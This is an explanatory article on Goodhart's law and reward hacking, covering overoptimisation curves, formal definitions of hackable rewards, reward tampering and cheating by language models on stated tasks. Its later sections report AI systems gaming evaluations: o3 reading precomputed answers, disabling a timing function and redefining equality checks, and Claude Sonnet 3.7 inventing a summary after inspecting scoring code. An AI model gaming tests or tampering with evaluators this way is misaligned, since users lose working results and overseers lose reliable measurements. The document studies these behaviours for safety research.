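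In the **adversarial** mechanism, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which they treat as possibly legendary, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more of them. Campbell's law, which is often confused with Goodhart's, falls under this mechanism. Under it, the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more others will corrupt it.

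The same act can fall under different mechanisms. A teacher changing grades is a causal case if the teacher is in charge of the measure, and an adversarial one if a school board uses the grades to decide the teacher's pay. Monetary policy, Goodhart's own subject, fits these two mechanisms best, because the statistical relationship fails when a central bank intervenes and when banks and firms respond. The regressional mechanism fits least, because it requires neither an intervention nor a response.

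The meanings of the new labels have already shifted slightly. Gao and colleagues illustrate the causal mechanism with an example in which being informative makes answers both longer and better, so picking longer answers does not yield better ones. Manheim and Garrabrant use "causal" only for interventions. They class the result as regressional or extremal when someone overlooks a shared cause but only selects among existing options.

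### What machine-learning researchers measure

Developers train many language models against a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy and people's actual preferences are the target. Measuring those preferences at every stage of optimisation would take a very large number of human ratings.

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of these for checking and used labels from the rest to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised answers against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

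They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original policy. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R follows these curves:

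best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β the later decline. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting level when d is 5, while the proxy score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n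 for the same gain.

Normal noise cannot explain the decline, because under the regressional formula the expected target rises with the proxy without limit. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism, as answers move away from those the proxy was trained on, but they did not test this interpretation separately. They ruled out the adversarial mechanism because they judged their GPT-3-family models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might fail for models that can. A gold model cannot reproduce the mistakes people make when they rate answers, so the experiment covers only the gap between the proxy and its labels.

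A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a useful proxy can produce such a curve. A model gives one of three answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary answers, the proxy correlates with quality at about 0.88. A single answer has an average quality of 0.74. If a developer samples four answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the average rises to 0.84, mostly because A is chosen over B. With 100 samples, C is almost certain to appear and be chosen, and the average falls to 0.47. The proxy has the same error with fewer samples, but C is then too rare to have much effect.

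### Later work on the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the decline in methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements of the answers as the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

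Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that a developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

They derive this from a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is drawn independently from a normal distribution. Allowing a larger K helps only until K reaches about ln M, after which the developer risks optimising errors in the proxy. To test the dependence on M, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the peak gold score from best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192.

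For the smallest proxy, √ln M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, while a straight line in M accounted for only 57.1%. Returns therefore diminish steeply, so that multiplying the data by 500 raises √ln M by only 40%. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain ln M accounted for 99.0% of the variation and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the largest proxy, however, √ln M fitted better than ln M by a statistically significant margin.

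Other proxies produce differently shaped curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which, depending on the conditions, the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then rise. It adds a simple case in which a proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but no amount of selection does harm because the proxy still ranks all answers correctly.

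### Strong, weak and benign

Experiments can trace a curve only up to the amount of optimisation they apply. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out what happens in the limit. They define the proxy as the target plus an error, and model optimisation as steadily raising the threshold for acceptance.

The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. With a light tail, such as that of the normal distribution or of adult height, the chance of exceeding a value shrinks exponentially or faster as the value rises. With a heavy tail, such as that of personal wealth, the chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so a single value can be far larger than all the others.

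Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises:

| Outcome | Expected target among accepted items | Correlation of proxy and target among accepted items |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | No condition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | No condition |

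The regressional calculation is a benign case. Across all items, the correlation between proxy and target is 0.71. Among items that score above 4, it is only about 0.27, because their scores are close together and the small differences are mostly noise. But these items are still excellent on average, and a higher threshold would select an even better group.

A falling correlation is therefore poor evidence of harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on training models for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward during training and treats a drift towards zero as a sign that the proxy has gone bad. In a benign case, this sign could appear while the target was still improving.

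Weak cases arise when the error has a heavy tail, the target has a light one, and the two are independent. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0, but a bug in the scoring software occasionally adds thousands of points at random. An answer that scores 5,000 owes its score to the bug, so its expected quality is close to 0, the average for all answers. More moderate selection would have raised the expected quality. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculation for a similar case, the expected target first rises as selection gets stronger, then drops sharply to the level it would have without selection.

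Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a strong case in which the error depends on the target. The target is always positive and averages 1, and the error tends to be larger when the target is lower. In one version, items with a proxy score above 10 average a target value of about 0.14, and those above 20 average about 0.003. A lighter-tailed error makes the target fall faster, the opposite of the usual lesson about tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built a case in which the expected target falls without limit, although the error averages zero at every value of the target.

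Papers use these labels inconsistently. In 2024 El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" for cases in which the correlation among accepted items becomes negative. Their example of a target that falls back to its average met that test, but it is only "weak" under the 2025 definitions because the target does not fall to its minimum. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call the same kind of outcome "catastrophic". The meaning of "benign" has shifted too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies it to targets with a heavier tail than the error, which Majka and El-Mhamdi put under "no Goodhart".

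### Whether it deserves to be called a law

The slogan is false as a universal claim. Goodhart's own wording, "will tend to", is easier to defend, and the results on tails help explain when the tendency appears.

Optimisation keeps helping when the error shifts every score by the same amount, when the target has a heavier tail than an independent error, or when both are normally distributed and the target varies more than the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the normal case holds even if the target and error are correlated. Their condition on the variances matters because an error that varies more than the target and is negatively correlated with it can make the proxy misleading before anyone optimises.

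Selection stops helping in another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, in which the target cannot exceed 1 and the error has an exponential tail. Past a certain threshold the expected target stays constant, so further selection wastes effort but does no damage.

"Harm" here can mean that the target falls from its peak or that it falls below where it started. An independent error can cause only a fall from the peak, because a better item is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. The accepted items therefore cannot be worse on average than the whole pool. For the target to end up below its starting level, the error has to favour bad items, as it does with answer C.

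Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and 16,000 texts by a chatbot with the larger one. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for texts with extreme rewards found only modest rewards. They infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too, but they can't be certain because they could not observe the errors directly.

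If errors in reward models were light-tailed and independent of the target, then by Kwa and colleagues' theorems the true reward would keep rising as developers loosened the limit on optimisation. Gao and colleagues saw it fall. The two groups tested different models, but the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, as Kwa and colleagues also suspect. If so, testing only the tails of the errors would miss the cause of the best-known decline in true reward.

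Heavy tails would still matter if future rewards had them, because they defeat the common safeguard of penalising a policy for its KL divergence from the original model. Suppose a policy earns a reward of one million on one answer in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the original model. Its average reward rises by about 10, but the penalty is tiny unless such rewards were extremely rare to begin with. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward this way with almost no penalty and no improvement in the target.

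A stronger optimiser can also turn a useful proxy into a harmful one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a proxy does worse than one that ignores the proxy, unless the designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. With the same limited proxy, a less capable agent can improve on the status quo. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". The proof does not show how much capability is too much for a particular proxy.

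## Reward hacking as exploiting a flawed training reward

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" for cases in which a designer's written objective has an easy solution that maximises it but defeats its purpose. This is the older sense of the term, and a more exact name for it is misspecified-reward exploitation, in which a policy earns a high training reward in a way that its developers did not want to reward. Amodei and colleagues listed Goodhart's law as only one of six causes.

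| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The reward depends on imperfect perception | A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes |
| A complicated system contains bugs | An agent runs its own code from inside a Super Mario game |
| The reward depends on an abstract concept that a neural network has learned | The network gives extremely high scores to a few odd inputs |
| A measure stops tracking the goal under strong optimisation (Goodhart's law) | A robot that earns reward for using bleach pours it down the drain |
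| The measure reinforces itself | Software that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still |
| A physical device computes the reward | A game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts the score |

Amodei and colleagues treated "negative side effects" as a separate problem from reward hacking. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way. The objective is wrong here too, because it leaves out the vase, but the robot still moves the box, whereas a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes doesn't clean.

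### The boat that never finished its race

Many later papers retell a case from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed a high score would reflect a good race.

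The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It turned in a large circle and hit each target just as it came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never finished the race. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

The score was the proxy, and the target was to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Clark and Amodei blamed a misspecified reward function. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) classified the same case as "reward gaming" in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for safety problems.

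### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) applied the term in their title to the boat's behaviour. The term means behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they had collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

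Krakovna and colleagues define a task's specification broadly, to include the reward function, the training environment and any extra rewards that help the agent learn. In one case, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. They count this as specification gaming because the designers' false assumptions about the simulated physics were part of the specification. Their opening examples include a student who copies homework, so specification gaming need not involve training or a reward function. The term is therefore broader than exploiting a misspecified reward, although some papers, such as *Proof-of-Use* (2025), use "a.k.a." to equate specification gaming with reward hacking.

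Whether specification gaming is a failure depends on what the researchers want. An agent that finds a loophole has shown that its learning algorithm works, which is a success if they are testing the algorithm but a failure if they want stacked blocks. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol and which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. They place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones, so the judgement requires knowing what the designer intended.

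Their account of the boat also differs from OpenAI's. They describe the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, a bonus that developers add to guide an agent towards the real goal. OpenAI says the points were the game's own scoring system. If the points were a shaping reward, removing them would leave a reward for finishing, but in OpenAI's account there was no such reward.

### When raising the proxy can lower the true reward

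Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out to give the first formal definition. They compare policies by expected return, the total reward that a policy collects on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

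J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If the first function is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point of true reward. If the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy also gives 1 point for the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because any rise in the proxy means at least one more of those two rooms is clean, which makes up for the point lost if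 the kitchen is left dirty.

That result assumes that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If the robot can decide at random, the pair of rewards becomes hackable. For example, one policy cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten, so its average proxy reward is 0.9 and its average true reward is 1.9. Another policy cleans only the attic, every day, and earns 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9.

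Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost always. If the set contains all stochastic policies, which may choose actions partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same expected return, or both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, but the theorem includes both.

The reason is that policies can be mixed and their returns averaged. If a pair is unhackable and neither reward is trivial, some policy is the best by both rewards and another is the worst by both. An agent that follows the best policy with some probability, and otherwise the worst, can achieve any expected return in between. Suppose that another policy has the same proxy return as a mixture that follows the best policy with 60% probability, but the same true return as a mixture that follows it with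 40% probability. The 50% mixture then has a lower proxy return and a higher true return than this policy, which makes the pair hackable and contradicts the assumption. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture on both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

This argument covers agents that pick one of two policies at the start and stick to it. For policies that choose afresh in each situation, Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion geometrically, using the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Excluding policies with a low proxy return does not change this, nor does allowing only a little randomness. But with a finite set of policies, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Language models usually pick their words partly at random,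 so the theorem about stochastic policies is more relevant to them.

The definition also removes the distinction Amodei and colleagues made between side effects and reward hacking. If the true reward includes a penalty for breaking a vase, a robot that knocks the vase over to move a box faster gains proxy reward and loses true reward, so the side effect is also an example of hackability.

### Doing worse than a reference policy

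Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that hardly any realistic proxy could pass this test. They want a definition to apply only to proxies that someone might reasonably choose. Training a model on the exact opposite of the true reward would lower the true reward, but nobody would say the model had hacked a proxy. They also want the definition to state how far the true reward must fall, because a mediocre result is not necessarily reward hacking.

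They meet both requirements with a reference policy, which they call the base policy. It might be typical human driving, or a language model before reinforcement learning. Their first condition is that the proxy R̃ and the true reward R must have a positive correlation r across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces:

r = average of [(R̃ − mean of R̃) × (R − mean of R)] / (σ(R̃) × σ(R)) > 0

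Here σ is the standard deviation, and all averages are under the reference policy. The proxy may be completely wrong about situations the reference policy never reaches.

If the proxy meets this condition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower expected true return than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if this is true of an optimal policy for it.

Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised for average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the ramps onto the motorway. This sped up traffic on the motorway but left the cars on the ramps unable to move.

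They tested the definition in five environments. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimising the proxy without a safeguard lowered the true reward. The units differ from row to row, and the figures for optimised policies are medians of five training runs.

| Environment | True reward, reference policy | True reward, policy optimised for the proxy |
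|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin doses for diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot answers, with a larger reward model as the true reward | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 |

An earlier study had already used the first three as examples of reward hacking, so the experiment shows that the definition covers cases researchers recognise. Because the experiment includes no cases that researchers agree are harmless, it cannot show whether the definition would wrongly cover some harmless cases too.

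An advantage of this definition is that it leads to a guarantee. Let χ² (chi-squared) measure how far the optimised policy's situations and actions have moved from those of the reference policy, and suppose that it does nothing that the reference policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain / σ(R) ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ(R̃) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. With χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the guarantee no longer rules out a loss. This suggests penalising χ² during training. In all five environments, the best version of this penalty gave a higher true reward than the reference policy. But these results use the best penalty strength in each case, which a developer who cannot measure the true reward would have to estimate.

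### Three policies on which the definitions disagree

Suppose that a developer has a reference policy and that training can produce two others, A and B.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 2 |
| A | 5 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 3 |

Moving from A to B raises the proxy return from 5 to 9 and lowers the true return from 8 to 3. The pair of reward functions is therefore hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

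B has the highest proxy return, so it is the optimal policy for the proxy. Its true return of 3 is higher than the reference policy's 2, so there is no reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, and the proxy is not hackable either. The table doesn't show whether the two rewards correlate under the reference policy, but this doesn't affect the conclusion, because the definition applies only if they do.

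A developer who could have had A might still regard B as a failure. The same problem arises with the curves that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models, where the true reward peaks and then declines. That decline already makes the pair of true and proxy rewards hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, but Laidlaw and colleagues count it as reward hacking only once the true reward falls below its starting level.

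The second definition also depends on the choice of reference policy. If the developer already uses A and takes it as the reference, B lowers the true return from 8 to 3 and counts as reward hacking, provided that the rewards correlate under A. Similarly, the boat does badly compared with human players, who finish the race, but no worse than an untrained agent that never finishes. With that agent as the reference, the definition would not count the boat's circling as reward hacking.

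Disagreements nearly always go in this direction. If optimisation raises the proxy return but leaves the true return below that of the reference policy, the optimised and reference policies are enough to make the pair of reward functions hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

### A property of rewards and an event in training

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a property of two reward functions, an environment and a set of policies. One can prove that a pair of reward functions is hackable before training a model. In the example, the pair is still hackable even if the developer stops training at A or training never finds B. They warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

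They also call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. For example, a robot might earn reward for washing dishes. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would have a low proxy return and a high true return. That is enough to make the pair of rewards hackable, even though the robot is very unlikely to discover such a policy while learning to wash dishes.

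Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable if an optimal policy for it does worse than the reference policy. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy that someone has actually optimised does worse than the reference policy.

Later papers often blur the distinction between a hackable reward and reward hacking itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) introduces Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking but reproduces only their definition of a hackable proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, credit Skalse and colleagues with defining reward hacking as the regime in which optimising a proxy strictly decreases the true reward, although the original definition requires only that such a decrease be possible. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues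 with the view that most practical rewards are hackable "to some degree", although under their definition a reward is either hackable or not. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites them for a description of behaviour, gaining high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward, which is closer to what Amodei and colleagues meant.

Skalse and colleagues added to the confusion. In their abstract, they say they define reward hacking, which they call a phenomenon, but in the paper they formally define a hackable pair of reward functions. A reader who misses the difference could take the theorem that nearly all proxies are hackable as evidence that nearly all training runs go wrong.

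### Reward tampering

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses "reward hacking" as the general term for reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards. In reward tampering, the agent gets a high reward by interfering with part of the process that computes it, such as the human feedback that trains a reward model, the observations that the model scores, the code that runs the model, or the place in memory that holds the result.

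The boat is a case of gaming, since the game counted every hit correctly. Writing a higher number into the game's memory would have been tampering. Such tampering is possible in theory in Super Mario World, where a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Developers can reduce gaming by making the reward more accurate, for example by giving points for finishing the race. If the agent can bypass or overwrite the reward, a more accurate one does not help, and developers have to secure the software, hardware and feedback.

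Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide tampering further into tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input. They study when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that tampering would help it get what it is optimising for. They describe separate design principles for each type, and a developer needs both sets to remove the incentive entirely.

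Some cases are hard to classify as either a flawed reward or tampering. When the cleaning robot disables its camera, the reward function works as designed on a black image. The 2018 paper lists observations as part of the reward process, so disabling the camera would count as tampering. Amodei and colleagues classify a robot closing its eyes under imperfect perception, and use "wireheading" for an agent that tampers with the device that computes its reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the people rating it thought it was holding the object. They treat this as a flaw in the human feedback and discuss tampering separately, but one could equally call it interference with the feedback.

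Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call its border with gaming "somewhat imprecise". If the description of the environment includes the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other action. That is a good reason not to base a theory on the distinction, but an engineer still needs it when choosing between rewriting a reward and locking down a computer.

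The term "reward gaming" has also broadened to cover all reward hacking. In the 2018 paper, it is one of the two kinds of reward hacking. In 2022, the NeurIPS conference listed the paper by Skalse and colleagues as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, although its abstract still says "reward hacking" and the paper treats tampering as a special case.

### Borders in recent papers

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) states that reward hacking is "also known as specification gaming", but then lists specification gaming as the first of six categories of reward hacking. The others are reward tampering, proxy optimisation, objective misalignment, exploitation patterns (exploiting bugs in the environment) and wireheading. If the paper reported how often specification gaming occurred, a reader who remembered the first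 statement would take that figure as the total for all reward hacking.

The categories also overlap. An agent that earns points from a glitch in simulated physics satisfies the literal reward, exploits a bug and optimises a proxy that no longer tracks the goal, so it fits three of the six. Shihab and colleagues built one automatic detector for each category and ran them on 15,247 training episodes. On the 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, the detectors had a precision of 78.4% (the share of flagged episodes that were real cases) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of real cases that they flagged). An episode among the other 13,091 counted as reward hacking if at least three detectors agreed. Detectors for overlapping categories may respond to the same fact, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is circular and report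 accuracy only for the labelled episodes.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, including Krakovna, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, also equates the two terms. It distinguishes flawed reward signals, which developers fix by changing the reward, from environments with too few constraints, which developers fix by removing bugs or adding rules.

Two cases fit this division well. Researchers trained agents to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemy units. Some enemies have shields that recover over time, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of winning. After the researchers closed this loophole in the reward, agents found a way to break the simulator itself.

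OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which circled in a lagoon to hit reappearing targets, is a less clear example of a flawed reward. Dharna and colleagues classify it as one, but they add that the boat would probably not have circled if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had had no lagoon. OpenAI might have fixed the problem by rewarding the agent for finishing or by stopping the targets from reappearing. Dharna and colleagues accept that the boundary between flawed rewards and flawed environments is unclear, because rewards and environments specify a task together.

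Their use of the term extends beyond reinforcement learning. One of their examples is CycleGAN, which had a training objective but no reward in the usual sense. Researchers trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. It hid details of each photograph in the map, in a pattern too faint for people to see, and used those details to rebuild the photograph.

| Source | Label for the boat's behaviour |
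|---|---|
| OpenAI | The result of a misspecified reward function |
| Leike and colleagues | Reward gaming |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Specification gaming |
| Skalse and colleagues | Reward hacking |
| Shihab and colleagues | Specification gaming, as one of six kinds of reward hacking |
| Dharna and colleagues | Reward hacking through a flawed reward signal |

Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" most broadly. They define a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward for a given answer. In their view, models can exploit this gap through needlessly long answers, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer, and tampering with the evaluator. They sort these strategies into four levels, according to whether the model exploits surface features of its answers, shortcuts in its reasoning, weaknesses in the evaluator,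 or the tools and tests around it.

Explaining reward hacking as the exploitation of a flawed training reward is useful when a reward model overrates some quality, such as length or flattery. But not every flaw is harmful, because a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The explanation also offers little guidance on solutions. A better reward model might make answers less long-winded, but it would not stop an agent from rewriting the evaluator's code.

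Wang and colleagues also list specification gaming, reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation as "synonymous or closely related" terms. They then use reward tampering as an example at their fourth level, which makes it both a near-synonym for reward hacking and a kind of it, much like specification gaming in Shihab and colleagues' paper. Goal misgeneralisation fits worst of the three, because it can occur when the training objective is correct and there is no gap to exploit.

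Another recent survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), keeps the broad term but uses it for four distinct mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting a set of tests, manipulating the environment a program runs in, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It recommends that researchers report whether a model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs they made, what rule they used to identify an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. An evaluator who doesn't know what reward the developer used in training can still report all of this about a model that rewrites its tests.

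## Reward hacking as cheating on a stated task

Language models receive many of their tasks in words. For example, a user may ask a model to repair a program so that it passes its tests, and the model may change the tests instead of fixing the program. Many researchers now call this reward hacking, whether or not the model earned reward for such behaviour in training. A more exact name is task gaming, which means cheating or taking shortcuts on a task described in the prompt.

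*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines the behaviour as an action that the model's developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on an evaluation function. The definition does not mention training. In one of the paper's eight test settings, a model has to summarise articles stored in files, but one file is empty. The prompt explains that a program will check only that every task has an answer in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code and invented a summary of the missing article. In another setting, a customer service model has to send each customer a link for rating it. The model games this task if it withholds the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones.

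### METR's post on frontier models

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) explicitly uses the term in the newer sense. METR, which measures how well AI models carry out software and research tasks, asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring software had already computed the correct answer for comparison. o3's code searched the running software for that answer and returned it. It also disabled a function that the timer relied on, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that every comparison with the correct answer came out true.

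An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a second set, RE-Bench, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR found these cases by inspecting unusually high scores and having another model flag suspicious runs, and then checked them by hand. In a comparison on an older model, each method missed cases the other found, so the true rates may be higher.

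METR contrasts o3 with OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which had no concept of a race or of what people wanted from it. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics task matched the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, though METR admits this scenario was somewhat contrived.

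In a footnote, METR says that it follows the common convention of calling any cheating on tasks reward hacking. It adds that "the model doesn't receive any reward corresponding to its scores on our evaluations". METR takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where the tasks were presumably similar. This is a plausible guess about the cause, but METR's tests recorded only the behaviour.

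The guess affected at least one of METR's classifications. In a programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from the computer, as if they were stored there, but they were not. METR observed this behaviour only in testing and was unsure whether it was cheating, but counted it because reward hacking in training might have instilled the habit.

### The exchange between Byrnes and his critics

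In 2025, when people were sharing examples of o3 lying and cheating, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to the newer usage in *steve2152's Shortform*, his page of short posts. He equated reward hacking with specification gaming and defined it as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning through strategies that the reward's designer did not want. The examples came from deployment, where o3 earns no reward.

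Byrnes accepted that o3 might have learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating. But he thought OpenAI might also have used a training process that never rewarded cheating, and that this process might have made o3 so ruthless about getting results that it cheated later. After another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had traced similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reward hacking during training, Byrnes became more sympathetic to the first explanation. He still thought it wrong for a customer to say that o3 "reward-hacked" by editing some tests.

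Rauno Arike, another commenter, suggested keeping "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" for any objective, whether a reward or a prompt expresses it. Byrnes replied with an imaginary customer, Harry, who asks o3 to debug his code and adds "Don't cheat." o3 deletes the tests. If the specification is what Harry wrote, o3 has violated it rather than gamed it, because gaming it would mean satisfying it literally. Arike largely agreed. In Arike's view, deleting the tests would game a request to "get all tests to pass", because no test would then fail, but after a request to debug the code it is just a failure to follow instructions. Arike considered it a corner case when a prompt asks for passing tests and also forbids cheating.

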